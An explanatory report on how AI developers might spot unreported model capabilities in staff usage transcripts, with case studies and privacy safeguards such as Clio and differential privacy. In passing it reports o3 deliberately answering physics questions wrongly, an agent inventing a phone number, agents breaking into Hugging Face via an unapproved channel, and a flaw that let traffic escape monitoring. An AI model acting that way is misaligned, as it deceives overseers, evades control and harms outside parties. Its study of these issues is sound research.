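# Finding unexpected AI capabilities in developers' internal usage logs

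## What internal usage transcripts are and why tests can miss capabilities

Companies that develop large AI models also use them internally. Their engineers and researchers have the models write code, run experiments and trace faults, and the company's systems keep a transcript of each job. The companies also test their models, but on tasks chosen and written in advance, so the tests can miss an ability that nobody thought to test. The earliest evidence of that ability may then be in the transcripts, among a very large number of jobs that went as expected. Can the developer find that evidence, and how strong is it?

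In a hypothetical laboratory, 3,000 staff run 200,000 agent sessions a week with the newest model. In 20 of those sessions, the model works out the structure of an undocumented binary file format from the raw bytes, well enough to read the data. Four people run all 20 sessions, and once they have the data, they go back to their work. None of the laboratory's tests covers this skill, so its test scores don't change. The 20 sessions are one in every 10,000, so a colleague who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them.

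### What a transcript contains

A chat is often a short, self-contained exchange, whereas agents can work alone for minutes or hours, using tools and revising their approach, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). A session is one continuous piece of work by a person with a model, including any further agents the model starts. A transcript is the stored record of a session: the messages, tool calls, outputs and, if the company keeps it, the reasoning the model writes out. Internal use means use by the developer's own staff for real work rather than testing.

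*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of an agent's run into inputs, execution and outputs. The division was meant for test runs but fits ordinary work almost unchanged. The inputs are whatever the agent has before it acts: the request, the available tools and any standing instructions. Execution is a loop. The model writes text, often including reasoning, which usually triggers a tool call, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The result or error message then feeds into the next step. A session may repeat this loop a few times or several thousand.

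In one of the file-format sessions, an engineer might give the model the file and a one-line request. The model prints the first few hundred bytes and finds a pattern that recurs every 48 bytes. It guesses that each repeat begins a new record and writes a short program to test the guess. The program outputs nonsense, so the model tries again with the byte order reversed and produces a table. In a test, a grader would mark the table right or wrong, but ordinary work has no grader. The session ends when the engineer stops typing, and anyone who reads it later has to judge from other evidence whether the table was correct.

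### Capabilities, tendencies and tests

A capability is something a model can do under some realistic conditions, even if it usually doesn't. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes a chess computer that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur, which makes it unclear whether the computer is good at chess. The definition used here sets a deliberately low bar, so the computer has the capability to beat a champion even if it can't do so reliably.

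A tendency is what a model is inclined to do when it has several options. One experiment produced examples of both a tendency and a capability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review into the App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable piece of human help. The researchers then read the logs and found two episodes that a record of success or failure would have left out. In the first, the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, although it had asked for help with missing credentials earlier in the run. Making up a phone number takes no skill, so this is evidence about a tendency, namely how often the agent invents information when it could ask for it. In the second, during the ten-day wait for Apple's decision, the agent handed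 its status checks to subagents and shortened its memory files without being prompted, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. This showed a capability that the researchers had not set out to test.

The distinction matters because models increasingly recognise when they are in a test, and may behave differently there. This is a serious problem for measuring tendencies but a smaller one for measuring capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model that completes a task has shown it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model may fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned in writing that it should answer physics questions wrongly, because doing too well would count against it.

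A formal evaluation measures a named ability using tasks and scoring fixed in advance. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get its best performance. Kirgis and colleagues report that supplying a missing tool frequently raises scores by more than 10%, and that agents in cybersecurity tests keep improving with each tenfold increase in the amount of text they can use. Flaws in the test can hide just as much ability. When Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. After they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that the same 13 models completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

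So testing can miss a capability because nobody wrote a test for it, because the testers did not bring out what the model could do, or because the test was faulty. Transcripts might help in any of these cases, but at first they supply only a signal, which is an observation that suggests a capability and justifies checking for it but does not establish it. A confirmed finding is a capability shown repeatedly on new tasks, with other explanations ruled out. The 20 file-format sessions could have mundane explanations. An engineer may have pasted in half a specification, the model may have found a decoder in the company's own code, or the tables may be wrong in places that the four people never looked at.

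### The case for looking at usage

Tests can miss an ability because a designer has to think of it first and then turn it into tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that standard tests favour tasks that are easy to specify exactly, grade automatically and run cheaply, so some abilities go untested even when somebody has thought of them. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $20,000 on a single experiment in which agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Such an experiment is too expensive to repeat a few hundred times to get an average. Many existing tests also can't separate a strong model from a stronger one, because both score close to the maximum. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, which "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

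Developers and outside groups are writing more and harder tests, but the work is slow, and models have so far been little help with it. In tests with results released in November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

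Employees use AI models for whatever they need help with at work, whether or not a computer could grade the result. This makes the tasks varied, though employees choose them and tasks at an AI company lean towards AI research.

Employees also often have the newest model before anyone outside the company does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models of the time for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from agents working inside AI companies. If a capability shows up at this stage, the developer has time to investigate it before the public has the model.

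The transcripts are produced whether or not anyone studies them. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent work a day at list prices, according to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The November instalment put the October figure at $2,400, more than twice what Kapoor and colleagues spent on their entire app experiment. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI has already paid for this work because it wanted the work done, so the only extra cost of looking for capabilities is that of reading the transcripts.

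People who favour open-ended observation sometimes compare it to field biology. Jane Goodall spent years living near wild chimpanzees and documenting as much of their behaviour as possible. Her method was less precise than a controlled experiment, but it produced far more observations, many of them about things no experimenter would have thought to ask. Experiments would probably have revealed many of the same facts eventually, but observation revealed them sooner. That speed matters more when a developer replaces its models several times a year. Unlike Goodall's chimpanzees, however, most transcripts go unobserved until someone builds a system to examine them.

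### The case for directed tests

Those who prefer directed tests have a good argument about controls and difficulty. A control is a comparison in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same, such as giving the same file to last year's model, or to the same model without the engineer's hints. Designed tests routinely include controls, but nobody runs them in ordinary work because the file only needs to be decoded once.

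The other gap is in measuring difficulty. METR measures the difficulty of its tasks by timing people on them, so readers of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) can compare a model's success with the hours a person would have taken. No one timed a person on the undocumented file. Its format might be very hard to work out, or it might be a common one with an altered header, which a specialist would recognise within minutes.

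Some researchers think the field is already too casual about experimental method. A talk at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, also discussed animal research but drew nearly the opposite lesson. Its speaker argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI researchers should adopt the experimental methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. On this view, experiments need to be tighter because models beat people on benchmarks and then fail oddly at real tasks.

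Evidence from inside a company can also be weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied in part on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Transcripts have an advantage over surveys because they do not depend on anyone's memory or optimism, but they still lack a comparison group.

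These objections are strong reasons not to treat usage as a measurement, but much weaker reasons not to use it to find things to measure. A directed test needs a target, and 20 unusual sessions can suggest one. A tester can then write fifty new file formats, time some specialists on them, and run the old and new models on them. The remaining objection is that staff could spend the hours they lose to false leads on better tests. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a version of this worry and answer that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional test runs. That is plausible for test logs, where someone has already chosen the tasks, but for 200,000 mixed sessions a week it depends on how many leads turn out to be real.

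### One success, a success rate, a trend

A log might support the claim that a model did something once, that it succeeds at a certain rate, or that it is getting better. Each claim needs different evidence, but people easily confuse them.

A single transcript can be enough to show that the model decoded such a file once, provided that the decoded data is correct and the transcript shows what the human contributed. The search for that transcript can be crude. Kirgis and colleagues observe that when the target is a rare incident, people can check each candidate by hand, so the search should aim above all not to miss any relevant transcripts. But a search that finds nothing proves little because, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, no pass over long transcripts is guaranteed to find everything noteworthy.

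A success rate needs a count of all attempts, including the failed ones. Dividing the 20 successful sessions by all 200,000 sessions gives 0.01%, which is almost useless as a measure of the model's ability because nearly all of those sessions involved no such file. The success rate would be 80% if staff tried the task 25 times, but only 5% if they tried it 400 times. Failures are harder to find than successes because an engineer who gets nowhere may close the window. The 20 sessions also came from only 4 people, so they shouldn't be treated as 20 independent trials, especially if all four were working on the same format from the same notes.

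A model can succeed at a task once without being able to do it reliably. If it succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. At *p* = 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Even at *p* = 80%, the chance of five successes in a row is only 33%. A large staff tries many different tasks many times, so it will come across abilities that work only occasionally. Usage is therefore a good way to learn that a model can do something, but not how reliably it can do it.

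Establishing a trend also requires rates from different dates, on similar tasks, with similar effort and help. Raw counts will mislead, because usage itself is growing. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates that growth from the value of researchers' usage at list prices. At that pace, the number of sessions showing almost any behaviour could double in a month with no change in the model. Rates can also mislead, because people learn what to delegate, and OpenAI's own figures for its agents' success on research tasks come with that caveat. If the invented laboratory counts 40 file-format sessions next month, up from 20, the model may have improved, or the four people may have told their colleagues.

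## Capabilities first noticed in ordinary use

Searching staff transcripts for unknown capabilities makes sense only if users sometimes come across abilities before testers do. Three well-documented cases suggest that this happens, but in each case somebody was deliberately trying out the model rather than getting work done, and in two of them researchers had already tested a weaker form of the ability.

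### Flowcharts from a text model

The earliest case comes from OpenAI. In *Hackathons and Model Capabilities*, Andrew Mayne recalls that staff explored early models by putting them into Slack, the workplace chat program, for colleagues to play with, or by holding hackathons, short events where people build things and show them to each other. Through such experiments, Mayne found that a GPT-3 model could write Mermaid, a notation that a small program turns into diagrams. Mayne could ask for a flowchart of a complex topic, such as how the attention mechanism inside a language model works, and get one. Until then, the staff had rarely seen these models produce anything but text. The hackathons also produced spreadsheets, vector drawings and files for a 3D printer. Mayne printed the first of those files, a plain block.

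Someone tried something, saw it work and showed it to colleagues. Mayne mentions no formal evaluation that covered diagrams, and no search of logs. It is easy to see whether a flowchart has rendered, so even one success is decent evidence of the capability. The account is weaker on everything else because it relies on memory and includes no success rates or later test results. Mayne also only thinks that nobody else found the capability earlier.

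Another of Mayne's demonstrations shows how easily employees could have missed an ability in ordinary use. Early models played tic-tac-toe badly until Mayne worked out how to draw the board, with dashes and pipes and no empty spaces. An employee who typed the board differently would have seen the model lose track of the game and would probably have given up. The transcript would have looked like evidence that the model couldn't play.

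### Photographs that o3 could place

In spring 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, a photograph of a beach that showed little besides sand, surf, a kite and a grey sky. The model correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Sceptics suggested that o3 had used the image's metadata, information from earlier conversations about where Piper lived, or her IP address.

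The blogger Scott Alexander tried to rule out these explanations in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. GeoGuessr is a game in which players guess where a Google Street View image was taken. Alexander used one Street View image and five old personal photographs that were not online. He re-saved screenshots of them to remove the hidden data and flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with Street View. He also used Piper's very long prompt, which tells the model to list raw observations first, consider several regions and then try to disprove its leading guess.

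| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but about 110 miles off when pressed for a point |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Kala Pattar, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, Nepal (correct) |
| College dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
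| Close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi, India |
| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

o3 missed four of the six pictures, but Alexander had chosen most of them to be close to impossible, and its identification of a particular rocky slope in Nepal is very unlikely to have been luck. The near misses are also informative. o3 ranked the correct river, the Mekong, fourth among its guesses, then moved it to first when Alexander added that the picture dated from 2008, although it chose a stretch over a thousand miles away. Six hand-picked pictures can't establish a success rate, but they do make the hidden-data explanations that Alexander set out to check hard to believe.

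Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the top division, played five rounds against o3. Willison (2025) reported that o3 won narrowly on points, although its guess was closer in only two rounds. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the image files. One set pointed to suburban Bangkok, and o3 dismissed it because the scene was plainly Andean. Patterson said in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that a web search probably helped o3 in the Austrian round, but that it was still very capable in the rounds where it didn't search. Alexander thought these images were too easy to show much, since about half contained legible place names. Other people's results were mixed. One reader in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* tried five photographs and got one exact answer, one correct country, two guesses in the wrong part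 of the Mediterranean and one on the wrong continent.

Users noticed the ability to locate photos, and a handful of careful amateurs confirmed it within weeks, but a directed test had found it earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for an earlier model that could read images, lists "geolocalization evaluations" among its privacy tests. Using public sets of photographs, OpenAI found that the model could usually name a city at best, and concluded that someone was unlikely to find a person's precise location with the model alone. University researchers were studying the same privacy risk by 2024. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, a reading list on what models can infer about people, also includes a report of GPT-4.5 locating photos shortly before o3 came out.

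In 2025, then, users found that an old result no longer held. This is less dramatic than discovering an ability nobody had thought of, but it may be more common, and it is useful to a developer. If the invented laboratory had tested file decoding on last year's model, recorded a failure and never repeated the test, the 20 sessions would be a reason to repeat it.

### Later tests of photo location

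Formal tests have since confirmed that models are good at this, though the results vary enormously with the images used and the people the models are compared with. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three top GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion. The players named the right country for 90% to 97% of scenes, compared with 88% for GPT-5 and 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested models that could move through the scene and models that saw only fixed views. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference. The people in that comparison named the right city only 7% of the time, so they were clearly less skilled than the players in *GeoRC*.

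Precise placement is harder. In *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash placed only 24.3% of Flickr photographs within 1 km of their true location. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave models street photographs from walkable city centres, along with a true but rough hint about the location. When the picture itself offered few clues, the typical answer was as far from the truth as the hinted place was, so the models were in effect repeating the hint. Zhang and Wang also tested whether models could judge if a photograph came from within 150 metres of a claimed spot. None of the five models they tested could tell true claims from false ones well enough to be useful. When the models wrongly accepted a claim, their stated confidence was at least 80% in 84% of cases.

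Jiang and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks had understated how well general-purpose models perform relative to specialised systems. In one benchmark, 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the training data, so a specialised system could do well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits. After the researchers retrained PLONK, the leading specialised system, without those photographers' pictures, its accuracy at naming the country fell from 73.6% to 46.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which doesn't use that training data, stayed at 66.4% and moved from fourth place to first.

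What a model can do also depends on the product built around it. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, ran 500 location tests in June 2025 and repeated them two months later with newer models. According to GIJN, a network for investigative reporters, Google's AI Mode, a search product that runs on a version of Gemini 2.5, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and every GPT model in the comparison. A laboratory that tests a model without search and image tools can therefore miss capabilities that its own staff see every day when they use the model with those tools.

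### Naming the author of an unpublished text

The third case also comes from Piper. When a large developer releases a model, she runs private tests on it, and in one she pastes in unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. She reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a column about a television series. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a 15-year-old college application essay. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly guessed other writers. Piper had turned off the memory feature and used a private session. She got the same result through the API, and so did a friend on a different computer.

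Other writers soon tried it. The columnist Megan McArdle fed Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter passages to find out how little text it needed to recognise her. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), it needed 1,441 words of one old unpublished piece and 1,132 of a science fiction novel, but only 124 words from parts of a eulogy. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, describes being identified reliably despite being "one of the most minor Internet personalities". Stevens also reports that the model identified another blogger from a long opening extract of a post, but not from much shorter ones. Some of these replications are weaker than Piper's because they used published text, which a model may have memorised. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) notes that Tom Chivers, for instance, used a passage from a 2019 book.

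Opus 4.7 couldn't identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, although it sometimes named other people in the same social circle. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, a Finnish researcher reports that the model recognised some texts exactly, but for others it worked out only that the writer was Finnish and incorrectly named another Finn.

One reader of Piper's article reasonably objected that Piper has publicly asked models to guess authors before, so a model may have learned that "Kelsey Piper" is a good answer to such requests. For another reader, the model kept naming other writers because a list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings was steering its guesses. After the reader deleted the list, Opus 4.7 named Piper every time. An analyst who had only the pasted passage and the answer would have missed the cause.

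About seven months later, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reported a large controlled study. It used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 anonymous reviewers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or said who wrote them, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each model saw one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for 5%. Very few of these reviewers can have been known for playing guessing games with chatbots, so the first reader's objection can't explain the result.

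The study also links the failures to how well the model knew the writer and how long the text was. In a separate question that gave only each reviewer's name, the researchers asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. It also identified who wrote 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, so Piper's 125-word text was an unusually easy case.

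A paper's topic helps Opus 5.5 identify its authors, since only so many people write about a given problem, but it leaves much of the model's success unexplained. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent research papers. When Opus 5.5 saw only topic keywords and had to name two researchers in the area, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text and a direct question about authorship.

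Researchers testing for this ability had come close to finding it before Piper did. Desai and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models identified famous authors from text alone but did poorly on less popular ones. In February 2026, *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs* described an agent that identified 9 of 125 scientists from anonymised interviews, though it could search the web. *Truesight* had also sketched a benchmark for guessing authors from short texts, with separate test sets to catch memorisation. Piper's contribution was to notice that a released model could identify a writer who was far from world-famous, from memory and with very little text.

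People also ask models to do things before the models can do them well. In May 2026 the magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a prize story it had published, and many people mocked the magazine for taking the answer seriously. Desai and colleagues found that by late 2026 the best models detected AI-written text about as well as commercial detectors, but they think Granta was a few months early. The prize organisers cleared the story's author. In a usage log, a session like Granta's would look much the same whether or not the model was good at the task.

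### How people found these abilities

In all three cases a person noticed the ability without anyone searching logs. Those people could tell at once whether the model was right, which a log reader usually can't. Mayne could see the flowchart, and Piper knew which beach she had photographed and which drafts she had written. A stranger reading the transcript of the beach session would have seen only a confident answer and perhaps an astonished reply. The model's own explanation would have been little help. Talreja and colleagues scored how well models' stated reasons matched those of expert players. The best model scored 44 out of 100, while the experts scored 57 when compared with each other. Piper thought the reasons Claude gave for naming her were often nonsense.

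None of the three abilities was found by searching public users' logs either. The closest case is described in OpenAI's 2023 system card. Before releasing GPT-4V, the company gave it to more than a thousand outside testers. It then analysed a sample of their traffic from July and August 2023 to learn how people used the model to identify faces, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The company was already worried about these uses, and the card doesn't report that the analysis revealed a new ability. In another close case, Kapoor and colleagues read logs and found an ability they weren't looking for, but the logs came from their App Store experiment rather than from public users.

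None of these capabilities was first found in employees' logs either. Mayne's Mermaid diagram comes closest, because Mayne was an employee using the company's own model, and any record of the session would have contained the diagram. But nobody needed a record to find it, because Mayne was keen to show it to everyone.

Laboratories may still have found unexpected abilities in their staff's transcripts. The published cases come mostly from journalists and bloggers, who write about surprising things for a living and whose readers can repeat the experiment the same day. A company that finds a new ability in internal transcripts is often dealing with an unreleased model and its colleagues' confidential work, and has little to gain from describing how it found the ability. Even if it publishes the ability, it may not report where it first saw it. OpenAI's card says that the testers' traffic helped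 the company refine its evaluations, but doesn't say which ones. An ability first seen in an engineer's session could likewise reach the public only as a test score in a system card.

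## Collecting transcripts and protecting the employees in them

A laboratory that wants to find new capabilities in its staff's sessions has to store enough of each session to check later what the model did. The same records show what 3,000 people were working on, where they got stuck and what they typed when they were annoyed. Storing more of each session usually gives better evidence but less privacy. The trade-off is worst for rare capabilities, because colleagues can often guess who came across one when only a few people have.

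### What a transcript has to contain

Suppose a reviewer opens one of the file-format sessions six weeks later to check whether the model really decoded the file. The messages would show only a one-line request and a later report of success. Most of the evidence for or against that report is in other parts of the record.

| Missing from the record | What the reviewer can no longer check |
|---|---|
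| Exact model version and settings | Whether this was the newest model or an older one running under the same name |
| Full request, standing instructions and attached files | Whether the engineer supplied half the specification |
| Tool calls and their complete results | Whether the model worked out the format or copied a decoder from the company's code |
| Subagents' transcripts, linked to the main one | Which agent solved the problem, and after how many attempts |
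| Human interventions | Whether the decisive idea came from a person |
| Outcomes, such as merged code or passing tests | Whether the decoded table was right |
| Failed and abandoned sessions | How often the model fails at the same task |

Tool results are the best evidence here, but they are often the bulkiest part of an agent's transcript and so an obvious thing to cut when storage gets expensive. They include the bytes the model printed, the nonsense output of its first program and the results of any search through the company's code.

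Human help is harder to capture because much of it happens outside the session. An engineer may correct a line in a text editor, or ask a colleague about the byte order and start a new session with the answer. If the laboratory saves the state of the files at the start and end of each session, a reviewer can at least spot changes that the model didn't make. To record outcomes, the laboratory needs to link transcripts to other systems, such as the one that stores the company's code. A merge shows only that somebody accepted the code. If a decoder has since read thousands of files correctly, that is strong evidence that it works.

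An incident at OpenAI shows why the links between agents matter. In July 2026, during internal testing, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved. One agent's transcript would have shown only a fragment of this joint effort. Ordinary delegation causes a milder version of the problem. If a subagent works out the file's header and the laboratory keeps only the main transcript, a reader can't see how the key step was done.

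The laboratory should also keep the model, so that someone can later run the same version on the same input. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident could not query the model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that such investigations should establish which models were involved, the conditions, the active safeguards, how the agent's reasoning developed, and any training runs that reinforced the behaviour. METR was writing about misbehaviour, but a developer that finds a surprising skill would want nearly all the same facts.

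### Sessions that never reach the record

Sometimes whole sessions are missing, and a reader of the remaining transcripts may not know it. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators at OpenAI noticed limitations in the data they first received, asked how the company had put the datasets together, and requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts. The investigators were on site and could ask, but someone who receives an exported file often can't.

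Two faults at Anthropic affected what its reviewers could see. METR found one while examining the company's monitoring of internal agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting on the user's computer, made the system misclassify internal traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

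The other fault gave about 50,000 outside contractors access to Claude models with some safety filters off, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A flag intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges for review. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could later run Claude Sonnet 5 over what the contractors had typed, but storing the transcripts did little good until somebody knew to go back to them.

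Both faults came from the way a system labelled traffic as internal or external. Such errors are serious in a study of internal use because a single wrong label can hide a whole team or tool. Random losses do much less harm. If the invented laboratory lost a tenth of its sessions at random, it would still have about 18 of the 20 file-format sessions, but it would have none of them if the four people all used an experimental command-line tool that didn't send its transcripts to the store. The laboratory can look for such gaps by comparing its transcripts with a separate count of the work, such as the computing time it charges to each team.

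### How Clio removes people from the results

The best-documented system for studying usage without exposing users is Clio, which Anthropic built for its public chatbot and now calls Anthropic Insights. It groups similar conversations and shows analysts a description of each group instead of the conversations. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system protects privacy. First, a model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, with instructions to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including names and locations. The system then groups the summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again with instructions to omit private details. Finally, a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

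Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect by having a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations at each stage, on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Text rated 1 or 2 counted as containing private information, which included details that pointed to a small organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. None of the final group descriptions did, and almost all of them scored 5. The rating model was 98% accurate on a test set of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details. These are good results, but a similar model does Clio's last check, so it and the rating model could both miss the same kinds of detail.

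In 2026 Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify someone from the group descriptions in three studies. They had two weeks and couldn't, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software.

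This leak is minor for a public chatbot but would be a bigger problem inside a laboratory, where many sessions involve internal tools and unannounced projects that colleagues would recognise from a description. Anthropic's threat model also assumes an outsider who works from published data and other public information. A colleague also knows who works where and who has recently complained about a particular problem, such as handling binary files.

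*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) put Clio through a harsher test, in which an attacker plants conversations to make the system reveal someone else's. The test used a local copy of Clio and 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset, with invented medical chats added. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the disease correctly in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from those facts alone. An attacker who answered only when confident did so for 17% of the chats and was right every time. With some other companies' models, such an attacker answered for up to 65% of the chats and was right nearly every time.

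Larger datasets give much better protection. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the confident attacker got an answer for only 2% of targets, even knowing five symptoms, but all of those answers were correct. The attack runs left out Clio's final automated check. When Annamalai and colleagues tested that kind of check separately, it failed to catch major leaks.

Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. An outsider doesn't know when Anthropic will draw the sample or what question it will study, and the planted chats would have to be picked in the random sample and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers given access to the system would know a study's design. Anthropic's argument is weaker still for internal logs, because an employee might know when the analysis will run and a good deal about the target.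 But an employee who wants to know what a colleague is working on usually has easier ways to find out.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, so nobody can say exactly how much they guarantee. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Take two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *E*,

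Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

ε limits how much adding or removing one record can change the chance of any result. Apart from the small allowance δ, a result can be at most about 11% more likely with the record than without it if ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. Procedures usually achieve it by adding random noise to counts before anyone sees them.

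*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to chatbot logs at Google. The system groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For the remaining groups, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the description from only the most common keywords, so it can't repeat anything private from a conversation.

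Google has since used the method on real requests to Nano Banana, its image generator. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes that work. It also reports that in earlier tests, evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to those of a system without the privacy guarantee, so strong privacy can still allow a good summary of common uses.

Unexpected capabilities are much harder to find with Urania, because its final keyword list has only about 200 entries and is unlikely to include a skill that nobody anticipated. The privacy-preserving methods that build the list from conversations leave out words that appear in too few of them.

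A better keyword list wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty follows from the definition. Treat everything one person did as a single record, and let *p*ₙ be the chance that the system reports file decoding when *n* people have done it. Assume it never reports file decoding when nobody has, so *p*₀ = 0. The definition then gives *p*₁ ≤ δ, and each further person can raise the limit only to e^ε times its previous value, plus δ. For four people,

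*p*₄ ≤ δ(1 + e^ε + e^2ε + e^3ε).

A differentially private system that protects each employee with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million has at most about a 0.003% chance of reporting something that only four of them have done. Even with ε = 3, a much weaker guarantee, the chance is under 1%.

The limit disappears if each session counts as a separate record, as each conversation does in Urania. With 20 sessions, the formula allows any probability up to 100% by the twentieth step. But the guarantee then covers each session rather than each person. For somebody who ran five of the sessions, the factor of 2.7 becomes 148, which gives very little protection. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes more generally that a user with several conversations can affect both the grouping and several of the resulting statistics.

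### Four people and a minimum of five

A minimum group size creates the same conflict. If the laboratory hides every group with fewer than five people, it hides the file-format sessions. Tamkin and colleagues accept this limitation and write that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic decided to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. Higher minimums make sense for published research on millions of users, but they would hide the groups that a laboratory looking for new capabilities most wants to see.

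The laboratory could wait for more people to discover the ability. If the number who had found it doubled every month from four, a minimum of 5 people would delay the discovery by about ten days, and a minimum of 50 by more than three and a half months. By then the laboratory might have released the model. If the four kept the ability to themselves, the group would never reach the minimum. The laboratory could also merge small groups into larger ones, but a description such as "work with data files" would cover hundreds of people and leave out the undocumented formats. Lowering the minimum to four would reveal this ability but miss the next one if only two people found it.

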